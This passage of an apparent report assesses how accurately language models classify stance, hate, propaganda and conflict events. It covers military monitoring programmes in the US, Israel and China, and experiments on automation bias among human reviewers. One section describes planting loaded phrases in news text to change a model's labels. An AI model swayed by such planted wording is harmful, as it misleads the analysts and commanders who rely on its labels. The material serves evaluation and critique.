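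The best model in that test, Qwen 2.5, identified stance without any training examples, with an F1 of 81 per cent for electric cars but only 68 per cent for the school year. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (2025) found that four large models missed 22 to 26 per cent of negative Persian posts. The same models often detected anger where there was none. An officer who used them to gauge unrest could therefore underestimate how many people were unhappy and overestimate how many were angry. In *Exa-PSD*, Ghaderi, Sarbaziazad and colleagues (2026) reached an F1 of about 80 per cent on Persian tweets and named irony and colloquial phrases among the difficulties.

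News is somewhat easier for people to label. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which covers the war between Russia and Ukraine, two people agreed on the stance of 86 per cent of sentences (kappa 0.77). Labels from Microsoft's phi-4 model matched one person's 73 per cent of the time and the other's 70 per cent. That may be good enough to compare the general slant of two countries' newspapers, but it is too unreliable to determine what a particular editor thinks.

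Two models, like two reviewers of the same image, can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is no substitute for checking against people. In *Understanding the Sociocultural Dimensions of Mental Health Discourse in Arabic-Language X Communities* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 agreed with each other (kappa 0.84) much more than with the human labels (0.63 and 0.33). The two human labellers agreed on 96 per cent of the tweets in the check. The contrast is somewhat unfair to the models, since the researchers chose 60 of the 200 tweets because the models disagreed about them.

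### Hatred, extremism and propaganda

For *ParsHate* (2026), Bokaei, Magdy and Webber had three native speakers label 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022 as hateful or not. Agreement between the labellers, measured by kappa, was 0.69. Given no training examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached an F1 of 68 per cent. A version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on the dataset reached 79 per cent.

Within that average, Llama 3 scored about 84 per cent on openly hateful tweets but below 5 per cent on those that expressed hatred indirectly, for example through sarcasm or allusion. Going by the make-up of the dataset, the test probably included only about 40 indirect tweets, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. In one of these tweets, the author asks Iran's clerics what colour of rope they would prefer. The question is a call to hang them, but none of its words is hateful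 in itself, and the model labelled it harmless. GPT-5 missed fewer such tweets but flagged more innocent metaphors. People also found allusions hard, with a kappa of 0.43 for cultural and historical references.

Llama 3 also misidentified the target of the hostility in a tweet mourning Mahsa Amini, a focal point of Iran's 2022 protests. The writer attacked the authorities and asked what they had done to "this girl". The model detected the hostility but classified it as gender-related, so an analyst counting attacks on the regime would have missed the tweet.

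Language also changes over time. A model trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 scored 91 per cent on tweets from 2021 but only 58 per cent on those from 2013. An agency would more often apply an old model to new posts, but it should expect some drop in performance then too.

A model that grades extremist material learns the judgement of the people who labelled its training data, and other readers may grade the same material differently. Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, studied jihadist, far-right and other radical posts in English, French and Arabic, which a contractor had graded by how strongly they called for action. Two linguists regraded the French posts and many of the English ones. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.43 for French and only 0.13 for English. A model trained on the contractor's French grades scored 66 per cent against those grades,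 but only 50 to 53 per cent against grades based on the linguists' work. The linguists' loose instructions encouraged personal judgement, which probably widened the gap. An agency will have a similar problem if its analysts define a threat differently from the people who labelled the vendor's training data.

*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) counts a sentence as propaganda if it contains at least one of 23 persuasion techniques. This definition can include a heated editorial in a friendly newspaper and may exclude a calm but false report from an enemy ministry. The table gives each system's F1 in per cent, averaged over the two labels.

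| System | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no training examples | 51 | 67 |
| GPT-5, no training examples | 65 | 66 |
| Small open model trained on the dataset | 76 | 74 |

Gemini performed barely better than chance in Arabic. The small model's better results suggest that an agency may gain more from labelling a few thousand of its own examples than from buying a larger general model.

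Slang can cause both missed detections and false alarms. *IYKYK* (2025), which examines extremists' private vocabulary, includes the word "soy" in one of its examples, and some far-right forums use this word as an insult. A filter that recognizes only one meaning will either miss the insult or wrongly flag recipes.

Any classifier that judges one sentence or post at a time has difficulty with quotations. When a reporter quotes a militia's threat, the only sign that the reporter doesn't endorse it may be in the previous sentence or the account's name. The main scores in these studies do not separate quotations from endorsements, so they cannot show how often quotations cause false alarms.

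### A low false-positive rate on a large platform

In 2018 the British government announced software for detecting Islamic State videos. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* says the software found 94 per cent of the group's propaganda with 99.995 per cent accuracy, and that only 50 in a million random videos would need human review. Channel 4 FactCheck's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists* reports that the Home Office and the developer, ASI Data Science, then admitted that the 50 were only the false alarms. Reviewers would also have to watch the real Islamic State videos that the software flagged, because they could not know in advance which alarms were false.

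The 99.995 per cent therefore corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.005 per cent. YouTube receives more than 20 million videos a day, so at that rate the detector would flag about 1,000 harmless ones daily. The security writer Graham Cluley asked in *UK Government announces tool to detect and block extremist videos* how many real Islamic State videos there would be among the false alarms. The table uses invented numbers of real videos to show why the answer matters.

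| Real videos among 20 million | Real videos found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,880 | 1,000 | 65% |
| 200 | 188 | 1,000 | 16% |
| 20 | about 19 | 1,000 | 2% |

A large company could pay people to check 1,000 videos a day. In the last two cases, an agency that put every uploader on a watch list without checking would list mostly innocent people.

The published false-positive rate also comes from tests on random videos, few of which resemble Islamic State propaganda. Military analysts watch a great deal of war footage, which resembles it much more closely. John Gibson of ASI told Channel 4 FactCheck that he did not know whether the software flagged footage of the Syrian conflict more often, though the company had worked hard to train it not to. If the false-positive rate for such footage were 1 per cent, 10,000 harmless war videos would produce 100 false alarms,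 compared with fewer than one at the published rate.

YouTube's detection system, which is separate from the Home Office's, made this kind of mistake when it labelled research videos by Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, as extremist. YouTube deleted the videos. Higgins guessed that the system had reacted to the soundtrack or to black flags.

Extremist text is rare too. *Beyond the pale* (2026) found that about one document in 2,000 was extremist in a sample of the text used to train language models, and treats this as a lower bound. At that base rate, a classifier as good as the invented launcher detector would have a precision of about 4 per cent. In Bokaei and colleagues' dataset, 31 per cent of tweets are hateful, partly because they chose half of the tweets to cover the whole range of a classifier's scores. Precision would probably be much lower in an ordinary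 stream of posts than in this dataset.

### Coding conflict events

Event coding turns news reports into records of who did what to whom. Automated coding is usually tested against ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. *LEMONADE* (2025) reports that ACLED's events are coded by about 200 researchers who know the region and language, and then reviewed in three stages. When ACLED's quality team rechecked 1,265 random events, it found the wrong event type in five, an inaccurate location in 12 and a missing participant in 32. That is very reliable by the standards of text analysis, but the check measured only whether the researchers had followed the codebook. An event could be coded correctly and still name the wrong militia if every newspaper had made that mistake.

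In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave six models ACLED's descriptions of 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, and asked them to classify each event as one of six types, including battles, protests and violence against civilians. Four small general models were right 62 to 79 per cent of the time, and two models trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED were right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. Raw news would probably be harder for all six, because ACLED's researchers had already sorted out confusion in the original reports when they wrote the descriptions.

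Some of the errors were systematic. Google's Gemma 3 labelled up to 18 per cent of battles as violence against civilians, but never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. Totals based on its labels would therefore show more violence against civilians and fewer battles than ACLED recorded, and a larger sample would not correct this.

Muki and Owolabi also report bias in the trained models. One model labeled events in Nigeria "violence against civilians" 31 percentage points less often when state forces were involved than when they were not. But its error rates for the two groups hardly differed, so much of the gap probably reflects real differences between the events.

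Finer categories make the task harder. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme of 15 categories in which a prisoner's announcement of a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding. Four small open models averaged an F1 of 46 per cent when given only the category names, and 63 per cent when also given definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. An older system built for the task reached 82 per cent.

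He and colleagues then reversed the order of the definitions without changing their wording, and 21 per cent of the answers changed. Two offices using the same model and rules could therefore record different events from the same news if they listed the rules in different orders. If an office reordered its instructions in March, that change alone might explain an apparent rise in threats that month.

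### Summaries of many sources

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested models' summaries of multiple documents, using news and conversations in which annotators had already marked the main points on each topic. Across five models, on average up to 75 per cent of a summary's content was hallucinated, and hallucinations were more common towards the end. Newer models may do much better, so the figure is not a reliable guide to current error rates. The position of the errors matters because a tired reader is likely to check the end least carefully. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) examines the same pattern in summaries of single long documents, including scientific papers and government reports.

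Summaries that paraphrase their sources are more likely to contain invented content than those that copy sentences from them, according to the survey of invented content. Paraphrasing can also attribute a claim to the wrong source. Suppose a mayor says that a fuel depot burned down, a militia claims to have hit it, and a resident suspects an electrical fault. A model might write that the mayor confirmed the militia's attack. A search for invented names would miss this error because the mayor, the militia and the fire all appear in the sources. To catch it, the analyst would have to check the sentence against what the mayor said.

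Copying sentences avoids some of these errors, but it can separate a sentence from its context. For example, "Our forces destroyed the bridge" looks like a report if the summary omits the next sentence, in which the newspaper says the bridge is still standing.

### Planted wording and machine-written posts

An opponent who knows that software analyses the news can word reports to influence its results. Muki and Owolabi tested how far wording alone could change a label by adding loaded phrases to descriptions of clear-cut events. Phrases that made the action seem illegitimate changed up to 67 per cent of a general model's labels for events in Cameroon and up to 34 per cent for events in Nigeria. Labels from the models trained on ACLED data hardly changed. The general models also gave untrustworthy explanations for many of the changes, so reading the explanations would not reliably have revealed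 the manipulation.

A militia's press office could perhaps get a model to record a clash as a massacre in this way, at least if the model is small and general-purpose. But the experiment put the altered text directly into the model's input. On the open web, monitoring software would first have to find the planted page, and other reports might contradict it, so the success rate could be far lower. It could also be higher if the militia posted the story on many sites and the model counted the copies as separate sources.

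Language models make it easy to fabricate extremist posts. Riabi and colleagues had an open model without the usual safety training write radical posts in the voices of invented people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. A detector that works as intended will correctly flag hundreds of posts like these as extremist, even though the people they appear to come from do not exist. Labellers agreed more closely on how radical the machine-written English posts were than on the real ones (kappa 0.51 compared with 0.26), perhaps because the model sometimes relied on stereotyped keywords. A detector may therefore look better when tested on machine-written extremism than on real posts.

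### Why posts are a poor sample of a population

Even software that labels every post correctly can give a false picture of public opinion. Suppose 10 per cent of the adults in a city post about a war, and 60 per cent of them oppose it, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. The posts would suggest 60 per cent opposition, when the true figure is 33 per cent. Collecting ten times as many posts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Counting posts instead of people would add to the error if the angriest opponents posted most often.

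The search terms also affect the result. Albalawi and colleagues collected tweets about women driving through hashtags such as "you will not drive" and "the king supports women driving". About 45 per cent of the tweets they kept were in favour and 45 per cent against, but other hashtags might have produced a very different balance. They also removed news accounts and advertisements, and kept only 332 of 5,006 tweets about electric cars. This filtering is sensible for building a test, but if an agency filtered posts in the same way and reported the balance as public opinion, its figures would partly reflect the filters.

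*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) warns that GDELT, a database that automatically codes events from news reports, relies heavily on English and misses much local-language reporting from sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. GDELT also creates several rows for a single event, so counting rows can make one violent incident look like many.

In a repressive state, open-source monitoring may miss the people analysts most want to observe. Iran blocks Twitter, so users there need special software to reach it, and analysts often cannot tell from a Persian tweet whether its writer lives in Tehran or Los Angeles. People who fear arrest may post nothing, or criticise the government only through the kind of allusion that Llama 3 almost always misread. A wave of arrests could therefore reduce the number of hostile posts even if hostility to the government grew.

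## Military experience with social media and propaganda monitoring

Armed forces rarely let outsiders test the software they use to monitor foreign news and social media. Most of what is publicly known about these tools in service comes from people who have used, sold or investigated them. Former contractors have described a badly run American programme, serving officers have praised a newer one, and Israeli intelligence sources have spoken anonymously about theirs. The evidence on China is mostly patents, tenders and companies' claims.

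### WebOps

US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, ran an online campaign against Islamic State called WebOps. *US misfires in online fight against Islamic State* (CFJC Today, 2017) reports an investigation of the campaign by Desmond Butler and Richard Lardner of the Associated Press. Web crawlers, programs that collect online material automatically, searched social media for people who might join the group, and staff with false identities then tried to change their minds. The company Colsa held the contract, and about 120 people worked on the campaign at an air force base in Florida, many of them as Arabic specialists.

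Six current and former Colsa employees told the AP that too few of their colleagues had the Arabic skills and knowledge of Islam the work required. According to one, translators repeatedly confused the Arabic words for "salad" and "authority", and people on social media mocked the references to the "Palestinian salad". Arabic writing usually omits short vowels, which makes the two words look the same, so translators have to tell them apart by context. Software can make the same mistake, but a former employee blamed Colsa for hiring young people who pretended to know the language.

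Another specialist noticed that a colleague was discarding much of the material he was supposed to analyse. He told her, while watching a soap opera, that it was in Farsi or Urdu. She checked and found that it was Arabic. A program that identifies languages could make the same mistake and cause material to be discarded. Unlike the salad mistake, which appeared in public, this one was discovered only because a colleague happened to check.

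Colsa also measured its own success, using a scoring team that read the exchanges and judged whether the targets' comments were militant or more tolerant. Three former members of the team said that a manager encouraged them to report progress even when there was none. One recalled being told to show some progress but not too much, because continued funding depended on a dangerous level of militancy. Staff also counted "engagements", or messages sent to targets. A former worker said that the software could repeatedly send one tweet to every follower of a target, so a report of 5,000 engagements often meant a single tweet. Managers presented these misleading counts at the weekly briefing, although the software had worked as instructed.

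In 2014, more than 40 data specialists from the Defense Department evaluated the programme. They found that any two analysts had only a 69 per cent chance of agreeing on how to score an engagement, and one of the specialists told the AP that useful conclusions required at least 90 per cent. The AP did not report how many scores the analysts could choose from, so it is unclear how bad 69 per cent is. With two equally common scores, kappa would be 0.38, a poor result. With five, it would be 0.61, better than the agreement on stance in some of the academic datasets.

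Suppose analysts scored each comment as either militant or tolerant, and each analyst made mistakes independently and equally often. Agreement of 69 per cent would then mean that each was wrong about 19 per cent of the time. Random mistakes like these would hide a change in opinion more than create one, since a real fall of ten points in the share of militant comments would show up as a fall of about six. Pressure from a manager is worse because it moves all the scores in the same direction. It can produce a false trend, and scoring more comments would not remove that error.

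The specialists also concluded that computers would score engagements at least as accurately as the analysts, and more quickly and cheaply. They may well have been right, but matching the analysts was a low standard. A program trained on the Colsa team's scores would also have reproduced any distortion introduced by the manager's encouragement.

Central Command declined repeated requests for information, and Colsa referred questions to Central Command. Colonel Victor Garcia, who led the responsible division until July 2016, defended the programme, saying that Colsa had done a good job, its data received enough scrutiny and the campaign was succeeding. The specialist said that managers had resisted outside assessment because it would distract staff who were directly engaging the enemy. Garcia disputed this but would not describe what he had done about the specialists' concerns. A 2015 GAO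 report on the programme's oversight is classified.

The AP based its account of poor Arabic and inflated figures on documents, emails and interviews with more than a dozen people closely involved, which makes it hard to dismiss. But three of the most striking stories come from one witness, who found the discarded Arabic and described the manager's instruction about progress and the colleagues who could not tell Hezbollah from Hamas.

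The investigation contains little about the software's errors. Nobody told the AP how many of the people found by the crawlers had any interest in joining Islamic State. Potential recruits are rare among social media users, so a crawler could easily have produced more false alarms than genuine leads. In WebOps, a false alarm meant someone received unwanted messages. The consequences would be much more serious if another office used the same list to decide whom to watch or arrest.

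### The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit

Marines in the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit (MEU), a crisis-response force, used generative AI for the first time to sort foreign intelligence during a Pacific deployment. Halldale's *INDOPACOM Deployment Snapshot* dates the deployment from January to November 2024. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, an extract from an MIT Technology Review article of the same name, reports that about 2,500 service members on three ships trained off South Korea, the Philippines, India and Indonesia.

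Captain Kristin Enzenauer used language models to translate and summarise foreign news, and Captain Will Lowdon used AI to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports for his commanders. Both said the system helped them get through thousands of articles, reports, images and videos far faster than by hand. In DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific*, Enzenauer describes a Vannevar Labs tool that filtered "all mentions" of the unit in foreign media and summarised them. She presented the results to commanders "probably biweekly". Major Victor Castro, a communications officer, said staff also used a generative model to summarise situation reports on classified and unclassified systems.

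The officers also checked the output themselves. One of them told MIT Technology Review that the marines still had to validate the sources. This is sensible, but the summaries need checking too. An officer may establish that a Manila newspaper is reliable and still pass on a summary that misstates its reporting. Catching that error would require someone who reads the newspaper's language, and it would use up some of the time saved.

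None of these accounts includes an error rate, or even an example of an error. Vannevar Labs' notice about the deployment repeats the officers' remarks to DefenseScoop and gives no accuracy figure, so it adds no independent evidence. MIT Technology Review also reported that the company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $99 million. A contract of that size suggests that officials had a favorable view of the product, and they may have seen test results that the public has not.

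Taken literally, Enzenauer's "all mentions" is a claim of perfect recall. A filter that looks for the unit's name would miss an article that refers only to "the American marines" or names only the ship. The unit could have tested this by having a linguist read every local newspaper for one day and comparing the linguist's list of mentions with the tool's. Without such a test, commanders could not know whether two weeks with few or no mentions in the summary meant that the foreign press had lost interest or that the filter had missed the coverage.

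Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, doubts that human checking solves the problem. In the institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, she argues that language models are highly inaccurate and that nobody could sift through the thousands of data points behind a conclusion to check whether it is wrong. She is especially concerned about sentiment analysis, which she calls "a highly subjective metric" that even people would struggle to assess from media alone.

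Her remarks are an expert's judgement, not a measurement of Vannevar's tool. The laboratory tests support her on sentiment, since people who labelled Arabic tweets often disagreed about their tone. Her point about checking is right for any single conclusion, such as a claim that coverage of an exercise was mostly hostile. But a unit can measure how often the tool is wrong without rereading everything. If a linguist read 100 randomly chosen articles and found 80 of the tool's labels correct, the tool's true accuracy would probably lie between about 71 and 87 per cent. At three minutes an article, the check would take five hours. The unit would also need a second reader for some of the articles, to see how often two people agreed.

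The Marine Corps' leaders were more confident. Lieutenant General Melvin Carter, the deputy commandant for information, wrote in guidance issued in December 2024 that generative AI could improve the accuracy of decisions. He also told commands to set up teams to assess which tools were suitable. General Eric Smith, the commandant, told DefenseScoop that because young marines had grown up with smartphones, his only concern was the security of communications links. But familiarity with smartphones will not help a marine notice that a summary has reversed the meaning of an article in Tagalog. Colonel Sean Dynan, who commanded the unit, called its use of AI "the tip of the iceberg", but his example was supplying a force at sea, where a mistake is easier to notice because the force receives the wrong parts.

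### Israel's Arabic-language models

Israeli military intelligence faced the dialect problem on a much larger scale. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian in March 2025, describes a large language model that Unit 8200, the army's signals and cyber intelligence unit, was building. One source said that the unit had trained it on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. The use of intercepts means the model is not purely an open-source tool, but it has to process much the same language as one, since people use the same dialects on the phone as in their posts.

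Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a public lecture that existing models could handle only standard Arabic. The unit wanted one that understood spoken dialects, for which few transcripts exist online. Ordinary calls were useful for training it even when they had no intelligence value. A security source gave the example of a caller waiting by the school who tells a friend to come outside. Training on many such calls should make a model less likely to flag everyday speech as suspicious, but it doesn't train the model to recognize which of the remaining expressions are real threats.

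The New York Times reported in 2025 that the army's Arabic-language model had trouble with slang and with transliterated words, such as English words spelled in Arabic letters. Both are common in posts and private messages, and both are hard to learn from older material because young people invent slang and borrow words faster than an agency can collect examples. The report is good evidence that training on a huge amount of dialect did not remove the difficulty, but it does not state how often the model misread a message or how often a reader corrected it.

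The three security sources who confirmed the model's existence to +972 Magazine did not establish whether the army had deployed it. They and others knew more about smaller language models already in use, which transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew, classify them and search for keywords. According to two sources, the army uses these models to find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source described a model that looks for words indicating "troublemaking", and said the army had also used language models to predict who might throw stones during raids.

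Far more people are angry than will ever attack anyone, so a model that detects anger perfectly can still be nearly useless for identifying attackers.

The tools also now let commanders in the West Bank read intercepted conversations in Hebrew, without knowing Arabic or going through Unit 8200's language centres. This is faster, but it removes the people most likely to notice a bad translation. Commanders choose suspects for arrest from a growing list, and one source said that sometimes a division commander "wants 100 arrests per month in his area". If 30 people in that area are planning attacks and soldiers arrest 100 to meet the target, at least 70 of those arrested will have no such plan, however accurate the software is.

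Several sources told +972 Magazine that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months, can be extended and involves no charge or trial. A trial might reveal that an incriminating sentence was a mistranslated joke. Without a trial, the detainee and the army's engineers may never learn of the mistake, and a record of arrests could make the software look successful. The Israeli sources considered the number of arrests a more pressing problem in the West Bank than the accuracy of the models. The two problems are connected, because if the share of mistakes stays the same, a longer list of suspects contains more innocent people.

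Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company whose employees worked on the project as reservists, said that a chatbot could find facts scattered across many sources, such as whether two people had ever met, but warned that its answers often make no sense. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, thought that such a tool might detect threats that people would miss, but might also draw false connections. A false report that two people had met could be especially harmful, because it may be enough to link someone to a suspect.

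The army did not answer the journalists' specific questions. Its spokesperson said that professionals lead a rigorous process for any use of technology, to ensure "maximum accuracy of the intelligence information". The Jerusalem Post quotes an earlier army statement to the AP that its AI tools make intelligence "more accurate and more effective" and produce more targets without a loss of accuracy. Neither statement included a figure. To support the claim that accuracy did not fall, the army would have to compare the share of wrong targets before and after it introduced the tools.

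### Chinese tenders, patents and prototypes

There is evidence of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants and what companies say they have sold to it, but there are almost no accounts from users. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for tools that would mine news, social media and business data to predict social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished systems.

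Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA sees decision support as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses among its officers. But officers who need software because they lack experience in judging crises are poorly equipped to notice its errors.

In *Artificial Eyes*, Haver (2025) found three likely cases in which the PLA or the Chinese defence industry bought or sought generative AI for intelligence, and fifteen plausible ones that she could not confirm. In one of the three, an unnamed organisation wanted to collect and translate news and social media posts, then have a large model answer questions about them and write reports. A contractor, TRS, says it has built an open-source intelligence model with technology from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that its customers include "multiple defense departments" and two military universities. Haver did not test the technical claims and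 advises scepticism, since developers and vendors have reason to exaggerate.

DataExa, another contractor, claims that its military model can cross-check whether intelligence is authentic, but a false report that many websites have copied could pass such a check.

The most detailed public example is ChatBIT, which researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and civilian universities built from Meta's freely available Llama model. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that ChatBIT outperformed Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on BLEU and on ROUGE, a similar measure that compares a model's summary with one written by a person. ChatBIT also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna described incorrectly. The developers argued that ChatBIT was ready for military question answering and analysis.

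These results are weak evidence for that conclusion. The developers ran the comparison themselves, the rival was a small model from 2023, and one good answer is little evidence that the next will be good. The two measures are also based on shared words, not factual accuracy. "The brigade has not left the port" contains every word of "The brigade has left the port" but means the opposite. A commander would need to know how often ChatBIT makes mistakes like that, which its higher score than Vicuna's does not measure.

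Chinese military researchers have also expressed doubts about language models. According to Haver, the paper that introduced ChatBIT argued that current models had serious hallucination problems and were unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence. Other researchers at the academy warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems in command and control could have catastrophic consequences. In 2024, an article in PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, argued that large models could not replace up-to-date intelligence. These statements are the closest thing to an official reply on errors, though Haver cautions that her sources do not necessarily reflect PLA policy. She infers from procurement records that the army rapidly adopted DeepSeek models in early 2025, when the risk was already known.

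Haver also warns that if developers train a model to conform to Communist Party ideology, its analysis may lean towards what the party already believes. An ordinary accuracy test might miss this bias, because testers who share those beliefs might mark the answers as correct. Comparing the model's predictions with what later happened would be a better test, but collecting enough cases would take months or years.

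By 2026, private Chinese companies were using AI to combine flight trackers, shipping logs and satellite images to follow American forces in the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Free Press Journal. This shows commercial capability but does not establish that the PLA used the results.

### How far testimony goes

The WebOps employees described a mistranslation, a mistaken language and inflated measures of success, and an agency that buys similar software today should test for all three. Their accounts, if truthful, can establish that these problems occurred, and often how, but not how frequently. The word "repeatedly" would fit five "salad" mistakes in 10,000 translations as well as 500.

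The lack of complaints is equally hard to interpret. If one in twenty of the Marines' summaries contained a serious error, an officer who compared ten of them with the original articles would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding no serious errors, and could then honestly report that the tool worked well.

Witnesses also select what they report. People who have left an unhappy workplace remember its failures, while officers at press briefings and vendors talk about successes. Neither group is likely to notice an article the software missed, so testimony probably understates how much these tools overlook. Omissions usually become known only when someone has a reason to go back and search, as with the missed public evidence about the school in Minab. To find out how often omissions happen, an agency would have to search a random sample of the material its software had discarded.

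## Experiments on people who review machine output

Armed forces usually answer worries about faulty software by pointing out that a person checks its output. Reviewers' own accounts cannot show how well this check works, because a reviewer who overlooks an error doesn't know there was anything to report. In an experiment, the researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong, so they can count how many of those errors a reviewer misses.

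### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

People who review machine output can wrongly accept it or wrongly reject it, and both errors have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes two accidents in 2003, which killed three people, partly to errors in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification. Established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

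Automation bias is relying too much on a machine. It can lead a reviewer to approve a false detection, or to skip a place because the software raised no alarm there. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

How often people accept advice reveals neither fault. A reviewer who accepts 95 per cent of a machine's suggestions is doing an excellent job if the other 5 per cent are the wrong ones. To separate the two faults, an experimenter compares people's answers with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. Suppose reviewers classify vehicles in images, with these invented results:

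| Advice | Reviewers' answers that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Correct | 95% |
| Wrong | 60% |

The drop from 80 to 60 per cent when the machine is wrong is automation bias. A rise to only 82 per cent with correct advice would have suggested aversion. A tool can improve the overall result while making people worse at catching its mistakes. If the machine is right about 90 of every 100 images, reviewers who use it get about 92 right, compared with 80 on their own, so the office is right to buy it. But they accept four of the machine's ten errors. Working alone, they would have got only about two of those ten images wrong, assuming that they were no harder than the rest.

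### The nine-country aircraft experiment

Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 experiment is one of the largest on this problem in a military setting. It involved 9,000 members of the public, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned immediately after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and participants had either ten or seven seconds to decide. The five easier rounds of these ten came first.

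After each answer, a supposed team member offered a second opinion, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Participants read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing. Its advice was right or wrong at random. These variations made eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so each person's first answer shows what they would have answered without it.

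Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice, and did so three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. They followed well-tested advisers more often than untested ones. They preferred human advisers to AI ones when the advisers were well tested, but preferred the AI when the advisers were still in testing.

The main finding concerns experience with AI. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They measured familiarity (having heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming, and using applications that contain AI). The table gives the estimated chance that someone would change an answer after getting advice from the AI.

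| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the theory, but the estimate for the highest level of knowledge, in the right-hand column, is tentative. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so it is based on about 110 decisions with AI advice.

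These figures also don't distinguish people who corrected a mistake on good advice from people who abandoned a right answer on bad advice. An appendix to the paper makes this distinction for people who had done poorly in practice. About half of such changes were corrections among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This is better evidence than the curve that knowledge helps, because it shows people choosing more wisely when to defer.

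The bigger problem is that most participants were bad at the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have produced 50 per cent. A person who is guessing loses almost nothing by following a stranger's advice, and doing so is sensible if the stranger has had extensive training. The experiment therefore shows when people defer, but provides little evidence of how much deference harms a skilled analyst's work.

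People who had failed every practice round changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Advice from a well-tested human analyst led people to change their answers about 24 per cent of the time, regardless of their practice scores. So when several people approve a target in turn, the second may resist the software but still give way on learning that a trained analyst has already agreed with it.

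### West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the military, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. They and Samotin later tested this assumption, and the results did not support it well.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets in a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point. Of the 529 cadets they contacted, 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In practice, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the comparison group 52 per cent.

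The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could have checked the answer themselves. Members of the public switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9.0 per cent of these rounds, and cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so this mistake was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates, adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, are 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for cadets. Because there were only 236 cadets, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 12 per cent.

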